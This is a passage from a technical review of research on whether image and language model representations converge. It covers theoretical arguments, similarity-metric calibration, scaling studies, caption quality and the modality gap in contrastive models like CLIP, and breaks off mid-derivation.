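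Architectural bias can also make networks similar before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Raw CKA can be high by chance, so the exact numbers may be unreliable, but similarity between two language models is still poor evidence that both have learned the same thing about the world. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) found that architecture alone produced no match across modalities. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, they compared an untrained text encoder with an image encoder and got a neighbour score of 0.010, exactly the chance level.

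### The co-occurrence argument

These explanations address why models would converge, but not what they converge to. Huh and colleagues propose one possible answer among others. They imagine the world as a sequence of separate events. Each event $z$ can appear as a picture $x$ or as a sentence $y$. Two events co-occur if they happen within a short time of each other, and $P_{\text{coor}}(a,b)$ is the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ as such a pair.

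Now train a contrastive model on pictures alone. It receives pairs of pictures and has to tell those taken close together in time from those paired at random. For the best possible model of this kind, similarity equals a known statistic plus a constant:

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P_{\text{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c.$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two pictures, which measures how much more often they occur together than unrelated pictures would. If bridges make up 1% of observations and rivers 2%, they would occur together 0.02% of the time if they were unrelated. If they actually occur together 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

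The last step extends the argument to text by assuming that each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, neither shared with any other event. Sentences then co-occur exactly as often as the matching pictures do, so a contrastive model trained only on sentences learns the same table of similarities, up to a constant, as one trained on pictures.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours so that those often found together lay close. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between them in two language models. The arrangements from photographs and from words both roughly matched the way people perceive colours. Colours are about as favourable a case as one could choose, since they are visible and have common names.

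For most other things, the one-to-one assumption fails. A photograph of Tower Bridge at noon and another at midnight might both have the caption "Tower Bridge, London". The image model then has two items where the language model has one, and the two items appear with different things, since street lamps are lit in only one of them. Huh and colleagues concede that this loss of information breaks their proof and limits how far two models can agree. They got better scores with longer captions, which fits such a limit.

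The equation also assumes that some set of vectors can reproduce the PMI table. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists if the world is smooth enough, in the sense that

$$\frac{P_{\text{coor}}(z_i\mid z_i)}{P_{\text{coor}}(z_i)}\ \ge\ e^{N\delta}\rho_{\min}\quad\text{for every event } z_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of events, all the PMI values for pairs of different events lie between $\log\rho_{\min}$ and $\log\rho_{\min}+\delta$, and none of these values is above zero. The term $N\delta$ makes this demanding. If the other quantities stay fixed, the permitted spread $\delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, so in a world of a million events nearly all pairs of different events would have to be about equally related. In the real world, bridges go with rivers far more than with refrigerators. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and point out that models could converge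 without reproducing the table exactly.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise four further objections in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. PMI may differ between image collections and text collections. A representation with a few thousand dimensions can reproduce a PMI table for billions of items only if the table has an unusually simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. CLIP and similar models adjust a scaling factor during training, which changes the best solution. Finally, the derivation covers certain contrastive models, and its relevance to language models is unclear. The last objection seems to me the most damaging, because the language models in the cross-modal experiment were trained to predict the next word.

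The philosophical interpretation of the proof is open to doubt even if the mathematics is correct. *Reality and Practice* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) accepts that representations are converging but objects to calling the endpoint Platonic. The endpoint in the proof is a statistic of the data, and the data record what people choose to photograph and write about. On this view, image and text models converge because human practice links pictures and words, and the endpoint can change if that practice changes.

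### A proof for joint-embedding models

Balestriero and LeCun prove a convergence result for a different family of models, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns from pairs of related inputs, called positive pairs. One term in the loss makes the two embeddings in each pair similar, and a second term keeps the model from giving every input the same embedding.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite set of states $z$, each with a positive probability. Modality $m$ shows each state through a rendering $g_m$ that never makes two different states look the same. In each modality, the positive pairs show pairs of states drawn from some distribution $\pi$. An encoder $f$ with $k$-dimensional output then has the loss

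$$\mathcal{L}_m(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\ell\big(f(g_m(z)),f(g_m(z'))\big)+\Omega(f),$$

where $\ell$ compares two embeddings and $\Omega$ prevents collapse. Neither term changes if all the embeddings rotate together. Suppose that every modality has the same $\pi$, and that the encoder with the lowest loss is unique except for a rotation. Then a single embedding of the world, $h^\star$, exists such that the best encoder for every modality satisfies

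$$f_m^\star(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h^\star(z),$$

with $Q_m$ a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

In the proof, different states always have different renderings, so an image encoder and a text encoder each just assign a vector to every state. The two losses are then the same function of those vectors, so they have the same minimum, and neither encoder needs data from the other's modality.

Uniqueness is the hard part. Balestriero and LeCun prove it when $\ell$ is squared distance, the embedding's dimensions are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and the eigenvalues of $K_\pi$ have a gap after the $k$th one. $K_\pi$ is a table of how strongly the positive pairs link each state to every other state. They don't prove uniqueness for LeJEPA, the method they use in their experiments.

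If the two modalities have different positive pairs, the root-mean-square distance between their embeddings after the best rotation is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\,\|K_{\pi_1}-K_{\pi_2}\|_F,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the gap. So the two encoders match well if their positive pairs link nearly the same states and the gap is large. This makes convergence a matter of choosing the pairs. Two photographs of one scene, or two captions for it, share only the scene, and Balestriero and LeCun call these good views. Two crops of one photograph also share its lighting and viewpoint, and two fragments of one caption share its wording. Encoders trained on such "bad views" can spend dimensions on lighting or wording, which have no counterpart in the other modality and which no rotation can match.

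Ordinary language models come into this because their loss has a similar form. For a context $c$ followed by the word $y$, it is

$$-\langle h(c),w_y\rangle+\log\sum_v\exp\langle h(c),w_v\rangle.$$

The first term pulls the context's vector towards the next word's, and the second counteracts collapse. Next-word prediction is a bad-view method because its positive pair, the beginning of a document and its continuation, shares an author, a style and a vocabulary as well as a subject.

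Next-word prediction could still connect descriptions of the same scene, but slowly. The representations of two texts about beaches move closer if both texts continue with "waves". But one shared word connects only a few of the many ways to describe a beach, so connecting them all takes long chains of overlapping texts, and therefore a lot of text. Common words also connect texts about unrelated scenes. Balestriero and LeCun use this to explain why language models match image models mostly through scale. They call the explanation heuristic because their theorems don't cover next-word prediction, whose best solution is fixed only up to an invertible linear map.

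Their experiments support it. They trained the same small text encoder on Flickr captions in several ways and compared each version with a separately trained image encoder. The neighbour score was 0.062 after training on pairs of captions for the same image, 0.047 after training on fragments of one caption, and 0.042 after training on next-word prediction. Putting two captions of the same image into one training text barely raised the next-word prediction score (to 0.043), so the training method mattered, not only the information that the captions belonged together.

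In a larger experiment, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the texts that accompanied 940 million web images. On the Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues had used, its alignment score with the image model DINOv2 was 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154, and a model trained to predict the next word on the same texts as the small encoder scored 0.111. The good-view method scored about the same (0.109) with 42 times fewer training samples.

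These results depend largely on where the good views came from. An AI captioner that uses CLIP's image encoder wrote two of the three texts for each web image, so the text already contained knowledge from paired images and captions. When a test replaced these captions with a paraphrase of the image's original web text, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This objection weakens the comparison with Qwen more than the comparison with next-word prediction on identical texts. DINOv2 also learns from crops of single photographs, which makes it a bad-view model by Balestriero and LeCun's definition. They say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

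The theorem also does not specify the rotation, but Balestriero and LeCun show that $k$ suitable pairs of matching images and texts are enough to find it under the theorem's conditions. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted such a rotation on words and used it to transfer steering vectors from a language model to image models.

### Shared attributes and shared hierarchies

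Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on one training method. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and suppose that every model represents an object as a sum of its attributes:

$$f(X)=A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X))+\eta.$$

The signal $Z(X)$ is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has, and it is the same for every model. $M(X)$ gives the strength of each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of $A$ are the attribute directions. Both $M$ and $A$ vary between models, and this variation is the bias. The noise $\eta$ is the error left over from learning on limited data.

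They assume that representations have length 1, that each object has only $k$ attributes out of a much larger number, and that each attribute present has a strength between $\phi/\sqrt{k}$ and $\Phi/\sqrt{k}$. Attribute directions must also be nearly perpendicular, with inner products of at most $\epsilon_{\text{dict}}$, and the noise must have length at most $\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$. Write $B=k\,\epsilon_{\text{dict}}\Phi^2+3\,\epsilon_{\text{noise}}$ for the total error and suppose that $B\le 1$. Their result then says, for any $\gamma>0$:

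- If two objects share at least $\frac{2k}{\phi^2}\left(B+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$ attributes, their similarity is at least $B+\gamma$.
- If their similarity is at least $B+\gamma$, they share at least $\frac{k\gamma}{\Phi^2}$ attributes.

For example, when $k=32$, $\phi=\Phi=1$, $B=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.3$, two objects that share 16 attributes must have a similarity of at least 0.4 in every such model, and two objects with that similarity must share at least 10. If a pair shares 10 to 15 attributes, its similarity can reach 0.4 in some models but not in others. This range narrows as the error shrinks, which would explain why stronger models share more neighbours. The strengths and directions can still differ, so the models may have the same neighbours but different overall geometry.

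Bangachev and colleagues tested each part of the account on 24 models with up to 4 billion parameters. For the signal, they trained sparse autoencoders on the models' representations of captioned images from the COCO collection and computed neighbours from the dictionary entries instead of the original vectors. This usually raised neighbour scores, most clearly between models of different modalities. For the bias, they subtracted each model's average vector and rescaled the rest, which raised the scores for every pair of models. For the noise, they used no images and compared text models on common and rare English words. The models agreed less on rare words, and the drop in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as would be expected from ordinary sampling error.

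The account assumes part of what it is meant to explain, because if $Z(X)$ is the same for a picture and its caption, the image model and the language model have the same attributes available from the start. A caption that leaves out the knife on the table violates this assumption, much as it violates Huh and colleagues' assumption of one sentence per event.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows for such differences by supposing that data have a hierarchy of levels. The abstract levels are common to different languages (or to images and text), and the surface levels are specific to each. The paper develops this theory for pairs of artificial languages that have the same upper grammar rules but different lower ones. It predicts that models represent translations similarly mainly in their middle layers, after they have moved past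 the surface of the input and before they start to produce the surface of the output. Transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, including pairs of transformers in which each was trained on only one of the languages.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish between similarity, in which the same items are neighbours in both languages, and alignment, in which both languages use the same directions, so that a classifier fitted on one works on the other. Similarity appeared without any mixing of the languages, but alignment within a single model required enough training sentences that switched languages partway through. Separately trained image and text models get no mixed examples, so this theory gives reason to expect similarity between them but not alignment.

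## Tests with more data, newer models and stricter baselines

The evidence that image and language models converge comes largely from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images and from language models released in 2024 or earlier. Three groups re-examined it in 2026. Gröger and colleagues kept the same items and corrected the scores for chance, while Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items and added newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues tried cleaner and more detailed captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* The groups' main conclusions conflict, but most of their measurements are compatible.

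### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Larger language models usually have longer vectors and more layers, and both raise chance similarity. To see how much width matters, take $n$ items and give each one $d_x$ random numbers in one model and $d_y$ unrelated random numbers in the other, all with mean zero and variance one. Let $\tilde C$ be the table of sample covariances between the two sets of numbers. Every true covariance is zero, but Gröger and colleagues prove that

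$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde C\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

Each of the $d_x d_y$ estimates has a small random error, and the squared errors add up in CKA. Its chance level therefore rises with the ratio of vector length to number of items. That ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the original comparison, so the widest models had a much higher chance level. The neighbour score doesn't have this bias.

Deeper models can also score higher by chance when researchers report only the best of $M$ pairs of layers. For unrelated models, the expected maximum can exceed the average chance score by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log M}$. Gröger and colleagues simulated this with random numbers in place of representations, and the best CKA was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

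Their shuffling method corrects for both effects by requiring the best score over all layers to exceed the best scores that the same two models get with shuffled captions. Shuffling destroys only the link between an image and its caption and leaves the width, depth and spread of both models unchanged, so any similarity that remains can't come from shared content. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores in the simulation.

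Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it was about 0.85 before and after. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which items are close but not in how close they are.

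A weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared geometry. Comparisons of language models with video encoders gave a similar result, though only the two largest video encoders showed a clear trend in the neighbour score.

### Whether the correction removes a real trend

Shi and colleagues object that the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose the real maximum rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.29 to 0.25, even if the best-matching layers have become more similar.

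Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 image models.

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, the one family in which raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The samples are small, with only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, but they show that the correction itself may explain the missing CKA trend. It is still unclear whether the overall geometry of image and language models converges.

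The neighbour score is also sensitive to such choices. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping of extreme values and only rescaled the vectors to length 1, the trend along BLOOMZ at middle depth went from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. Both trends are fragile evidence because a routine preprocessing step can reverse them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items converge both locally and globally, but that the evidence is weaker when the comparison requires closer agreement on distances. Its global measure is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that an image model's tree shares with a language model's tree join an item to its nearest neighbour. The remaining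 shared links were more common than chance would predict, but their number did not clearly grow with model size. The tree measure therefore adds little to the evidence from the neighbour score.

### From 1,024 items to 15 million

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their nearest neighbours among more candidates, first a million items from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. With a million candidates, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2. For captions, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B.

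As more candidates were added, the nearest neighbours got closer and the two models shared a smaller fraction of them. At $k=10$ the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, and at $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, but it means that more than 99% of the neighbours differed. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

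Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same modality to test whether any two models would disagree more when they have more candidates. Two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes shared 59% to 62% of their nearest neighbours at every collection size tested, up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 shared 35% to 45%. No same-modality pair lost more than half its score at $k=1$, while the score across modalities fell about fiftyfold. Choosing the layers again for each collection size made no difference, nor did using stronger models or other model families. New captions of about 500 words, written by Google's Gemini for all one million Wikipedia images, raised the scores but did not stop the fall.

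The score stayed stable when $k$ was kept at one hundredth of the collection's size. Huh and colleagues had used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about one in a hundred, so they had measured agreement on fairly coarse neighbourhoods. So had Gröger and colleagues, whose "local" similarity used the same numbers. The link with language ability also depended on $k$. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 better at $k=10$, but the trend came back at $k=10{,}000$.

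Shi and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from the COCO collection. As the sets grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score across modalities fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. They attribute at least part of such a drop to the change of scale, which is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading. The score falls faster the more two models disagree at short distances. According to their fitted slopes, making the collection 64 times larger leaves about 9% of the original score for an image model paired with a language model, 42% for two image models, and 96% for two copies of a language model trained from different random starting points.

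One kind of drop in the neighbour score comes from how it is measured. Koepke and colleagues added up to 12 generated images to each caption in a set. The score at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA and RSA barely changed. This happened because an image's closest neighbours were now the other images for its caption, while the caption's closest neighbours were still captions of something else. Such cases are common in real collections. In the Wikipedia data, about a quarter of the images had more than one caption, so a low neighbour score can partly reflect how people reuse pictures.

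### Newer language models

To see whether the trend of 2024 continued, Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models. They fitted a straight line to the 19 models that Huh and colleagues had used, predicting each model's neighbour score with DINOv2 from its result on a benchmark. They then applied the line to the other 36, which are more recent. The table gives the $R^2$ of these predictions, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the line does no better than assigning every model the group's average, and a negative value means it does worse.

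| Benchmark | Ability tested | 19 original models | 36 recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend did not hold on the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Recent models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original set, matched DINOv2 no better than it had. The trend partly continued on the two benchmarks closest to plain language modelling. However, it failed there too when Koepke and colleagues looked only at recent models without instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't explain the failure. Calibrated CKA and RSA gave negative values on all six benchmarks.

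A negative $R^2$ shows that the line fitted to the original models predicts the new ones badly, but the new models could still follow a gentler upward trend. For three of the benchmarks, the line explained less than half of the variation even among the original models. The image model also stayed the same throughout, and this may limit how well any language model can match it. Nobody has yet tested what happens when image and language models improve together.

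Other measurements also suggest that increasing model size now adds little similarity. In Balestriero and LeCun's comparison with DINOv2, the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.125 and 0.118, not far below the 0.154 of the 72-billion-parameter version. Murphy and Brostow compared only language models, using the directions that make each model more likely to produce a given word. The similarity of these directions across model families grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. They used a version of CKA with a chance level of zero, so width can't account for the earlier growth.

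### What the two modalities share

Koepke and colleagues also compared the agreement between image and language models with the agreement between two image models. They tested the image model DINOv2 against 12 language models, using photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories, and captions of up to 500 words written by Gemini. Agreement between image and language models was 83–92% of the level between image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA.

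To find out why the two measures differ so much, they rebuilt each representation from its largest directions of variation and gradually added the smaller ones. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75 with the first three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. CKA hardly changed because those three directions account for 80% of its weight, though they hold less than a third of the variance in either model.

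Two image models or two language models lost at most 0.02 in the same test, so the smaller directions aren't just noise. Each modality has a consistent fine structure that the other doesn't match. Balestriero and LeCun found a similar pattern with encoders they trained on Flickr photographs and captions. After the best rotation, the correlation between image and text embeddings was 0.70 along the largest direction of the text space and about 0.1 by the 60th. They caution that noise in the small directions would produce the same pattern.

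Image and language models also partly agree on which items within a category are similar. When Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately inside each ImageNet category, the agreement between modalities was 77–85% of the level between image models, much higher than for the full ordering. If a language model places the captions of two spaniel images close together, there is a fair chance that an image model does the same with the images. The models' agreement on how categories relate to each other is also imperfect. When each category was reduced to its average, RSA was 0.79 across modalities and at least 0.94 between image models.

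### The dispute over captions

Some of the missing agreement must come from captions that leave things out, but studies differ on how much. Koepke and colleagues found that on the 1,024 Wikipedia images, RSA between DINOv2 and the language models rose from 0.48 with the shortest Gemini captions to 0.64 with longer ones, and stopped rising at about 250 words. On ImageNet, agreement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the level between models of the same modality. The language models' representations stayed similar to each other at every caption length, so they evidently captured the extra detail consistently, but beyond those lengths it didn't bring them closer to the image model.

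The original Wikipedia captions did worse than any of these. They were so uninformative that even two language models from different families agreed less on them, with an RSA of 0.75 compared with at least 0.92 on the Gemini captions. Koepke and colleagues point out that Gröger and colleagues used these captions, which limited the agreement they could find before applying any correction.

Herbst and colleagues suspected that poor captions had also hidden the effect of language ability. They tested 21 language models, old and new, against the image model DINOv3 on several collections and correlated each model's neighbour score with its MMLU result.

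| Collection | Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Short, written by AI | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT | Short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI | Long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened | Summaries of about 10% of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The correlation on DOCCI did not change after calibration, and it was 0.73 with ARC Challenge in place of MMLU. Since the shortened captions did nearly as well as the full ones, Herbst and colleagues conclude that clean, informative captions matter more than long ones. But the shortening may have been milder than intended. In the one example they print, a description of a teddy bear goes from about 177 words to 35 but keeps all the main objects.

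This reply weakens the claim that the trend has ended, but it doesn't restore the original claim. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.66, and just above 0 to about 0.75 for one of 0.46, so DOCCI's advantage over Wikipedia is uncertain. Koepke and colleagues also asked a different question, which was whether a line fitted to old models predicts new ones. A single correlation across old and new models can be high even if the newest ones have levelled off. Neither group found a reliable link with school mathematics. Herbst and colleagues suggest that benchmarks like MMLU depend on knowledge about the world, which images also contain, and that arithmetic does not.

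Their experiment also used $k=10$ and 1,024 items, so it too measures coarse neighbourhoods. It can show that better language models agree more with image models about the closest 1% of items when the captions are good. It doesn't test whether they also agree more about the closest few among millions, and Koepke and colleagues' test with long captions on a million images gives little reason to expect that they do.

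### Where the match sits, and how CLIP compares

Earlier studies reported only the best pair of layers. Herbst and colleagues measured every pair and found that the match between modalities appears mainly in later layers but is never strongest in the last one. For DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia items, the score peaked at 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The score between two image models peaked at 0.538 on the same items, and the score between two language models reached about 0.5.

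The match also occupies a small part of each space. Herbst and colleagues compressed the representations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. About 100 dimensions preserved most of the neighbour score, compared with between 1,536 and 5,120 in the full language representations. Much stronger compression destroyed the match. RSA on ImageNet, by contrast, was highest with only three directions. A few directions can rank distances between broad groups quite well, but picking ten neighbours out of 1,024 takes more detail.

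CLIP's developers trained its image and text encoders to agree, but the two had a neighbour score of only 0.29 on DOCCI, while DINOv2 or DINOv3 paired with a separately trained text embedding model scored above 0.3. These pairs also scored higher than CLIP on COCO, where CLIP scored 0.32. On the Wikipedia items, CLIP did better than DINOv3 with Qwen3-8B, at 0.199. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on images and text together, did best across modalities, with 0.41 on COCO and 0.45 on DOCCI.

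Models with no joint training can match CLIP on this measure, though they lack its shared space for images and text. CLIP was at some disadvantage on DOCCI because its text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, so Herbst and colleagues had to split the long captions and average the results.

### The version of the premise that survives

The argument for carrying tools from text to images started from the premise that image and text representations converge with scale. All three re-examinations support a narrower version of that premise. Image and language models share coarse neighbourhoods far more than chance would explain, and better language models tend to share more of them with image models. These gains have slowed or stopped among recent models, at least on Wikipedia captions, and agreement between image and language models remains well below agreement between two models of the same modality.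 None of the three found fine-grained agreement that increases with scale.

How much convergence helps an overseer therefore depends on how subtle the property is. Pictures of weapons and texts about weapons may well occupy corresponding regions in two separately trained models, but the difference between a replica and a working gun is more likely to depend on details that image and text models represent differently.

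Coarse agreement may be stronger than the neighbour scores alone suggest. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotation between a language model and image classifiers trained without text, and it also worked on classes they had left out, where a word's direction raised the score of the matching class above almost all others. This is evidence that the representations share geometry as well as neighbours, although the classes are whole categories of object, the level at which the other studies also find the best match.

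High similarity can be a poor guide to what models do with their representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared language models with each other on 800 reasoning problems. Their similarity, measured by CKA, was higher on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics problems. Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer became readable and 0.274 in the layers after. A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer was correct had 66% accuracy on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the directions the probe relied on, at most 5.5% of answers changed.

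## The gap between image and text embeddings in contrastive models

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions of their shared space, even though CLIP, unlike separately trained models, is meant to place each picture near its caption. They found the same separation in contrastive models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

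### The contrastive loss

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ images with their captions. The encoders turn image $i$ into an embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ and caption $j$ into an embedding $\mathbf{y}_j$, both rescaled to length 1, so the product $a_{ij}=\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j$ is their cosine similarity. The batch gives an $N\times N$ table of similarities, with the $N$ matched pairs on the diagonal and the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs everywhere else. The loss for choosing captions is

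$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{\log p_1+\dots+\log p_N}{N},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{a_{ii}/\tau}}{e^{a_{i1}/\tau}+\dots+e^{a_{iN}/\tau}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ among those in the batch. A second loss does the same for choosing an image for each caption, and CLIP's training minimises the average of the two.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probability of a match. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with another. At $\tau=1$ the model gives the right caption only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times the probability of the other. At $\tau=0.01$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. CLIP learns its temperature during training and ends up at 0.01, so it can give a match a probability close to 1 even when the similarity is low.

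This loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding 0.4 to every entry in the table would leave it unchanged. The loss also never compares two images or two captions with each other. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) stresses this point because mismatched pairs therefore push images away from captions, but nothing directly pushes images away from other images.

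Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that the contrastive loss is lowest when there is no gap, with every image having exactly the same embedding as its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere. The proof assumes unlimited data and encoders that can produce any arrangement of embeddings. Real models do have a gap, and researchers disagree about why.

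### Measuring the gap

Liang and colleagues define the modality gap as the difference between the mean image embedding $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ and the mean text embedding $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$:

$$\mathbf{g}=\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}.$$

For CLIP, on 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, the vector between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding has length 0.82, out of a maximum of 2. Some researchers instead report the angle between the two means, or train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. The classifier gets 50% right if the two sets are fully mixed and 100% if they are separate.

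These measures can disagree. Schrodi and colleagues give the example of two sets of embeddings that fill the same region, but with one rotated within it. The distance between the means would be small, even though each image would be far from its own caption.

Retrieval can work despite a large gap. Imagine that every caption's embedding consists of a part $\mathbf{y}'_j$ that reflects its content and an offset $\mathbf{o}$ that all captions share. An image's similarity with caption $j$ is then

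$$\mathbf{x}\cdot(\mathbf{y}'_j+\mathbf{o})=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}'_j+\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{o}.$$

The last term is the same for every caption, so the offset shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change which caption ranks first. It can change the ranking when a caption is used to search for an image, because $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{o}$ can differ between images. This doesn't happen if the offset is perpendicular to the directions in which images vary. Schrodi and colleagues cite earlier work that found this to be roughly true, though in practice the gap is not exactly a constant offset.

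### Separate cones at the start of training

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the encoders' random initial weights. An encoder with random weights produces embeddings that lie in a narrow cone. Pairs of embeddings from an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and the cone remained when the inputs were random noise. Liang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a random layer with a standard non-linearity makes two vectors more similar with high probability, so deeper networks have narrower cones. When they initialised one network 25 times, they got 25 distinct cones. CLIP's image and text embeddings therefore start out far apart, and would do so even if both encoders received the same data.

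They then asked why training doesn't bring the cones together. They moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the gap vector, rescaled them to length 1, and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. This rise gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. Consistent with this, when they fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures, each higher temperature produced a smaller gap.

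Liang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on COCO. One started with the usual gap of 1.19 and ended at 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 during training. The starting cones evidently affect how large the gap becomes, but they can't be the whole explanation, because training produced a large gap even when the initial one was near zero.

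### A gap that the loss creates

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed every cause of the gap that earlier work had suggested. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, used identical images as the matched pairs, and aligned the two sets of embeddings before training. They trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could not distinguish the two encoders' embeddings before training, but it did so perfectly afterward. They concluded that the contrastive loss creates the separation and proposed calling it a "contrastive gap".

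However, the distance between the means rose only from 0.00 to 0.06, compared with 0.82 in CLIP. The experiment shows that the loss can make two sets of embeddings separable, but not why the offset in CLIP is so large.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, produced a large gap in a similar experiment. They gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of copies of the same handwritten digit, with random rotation, cropping and noise applied separately to each copy. At a temperature of 0.01, the distance between the encoders' mean embeddings reached 0.75, and a classifier could perfectly separate the two sets of embeddings. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07 and the classifier did little better than chance. The large gap therefore needed a low temperature, and neither different modalities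 nor different starting cones could have caused it.

Their analysis suggests a mechanism. With $a_{ij}$ again standing for the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ at very low temperatures is approximately

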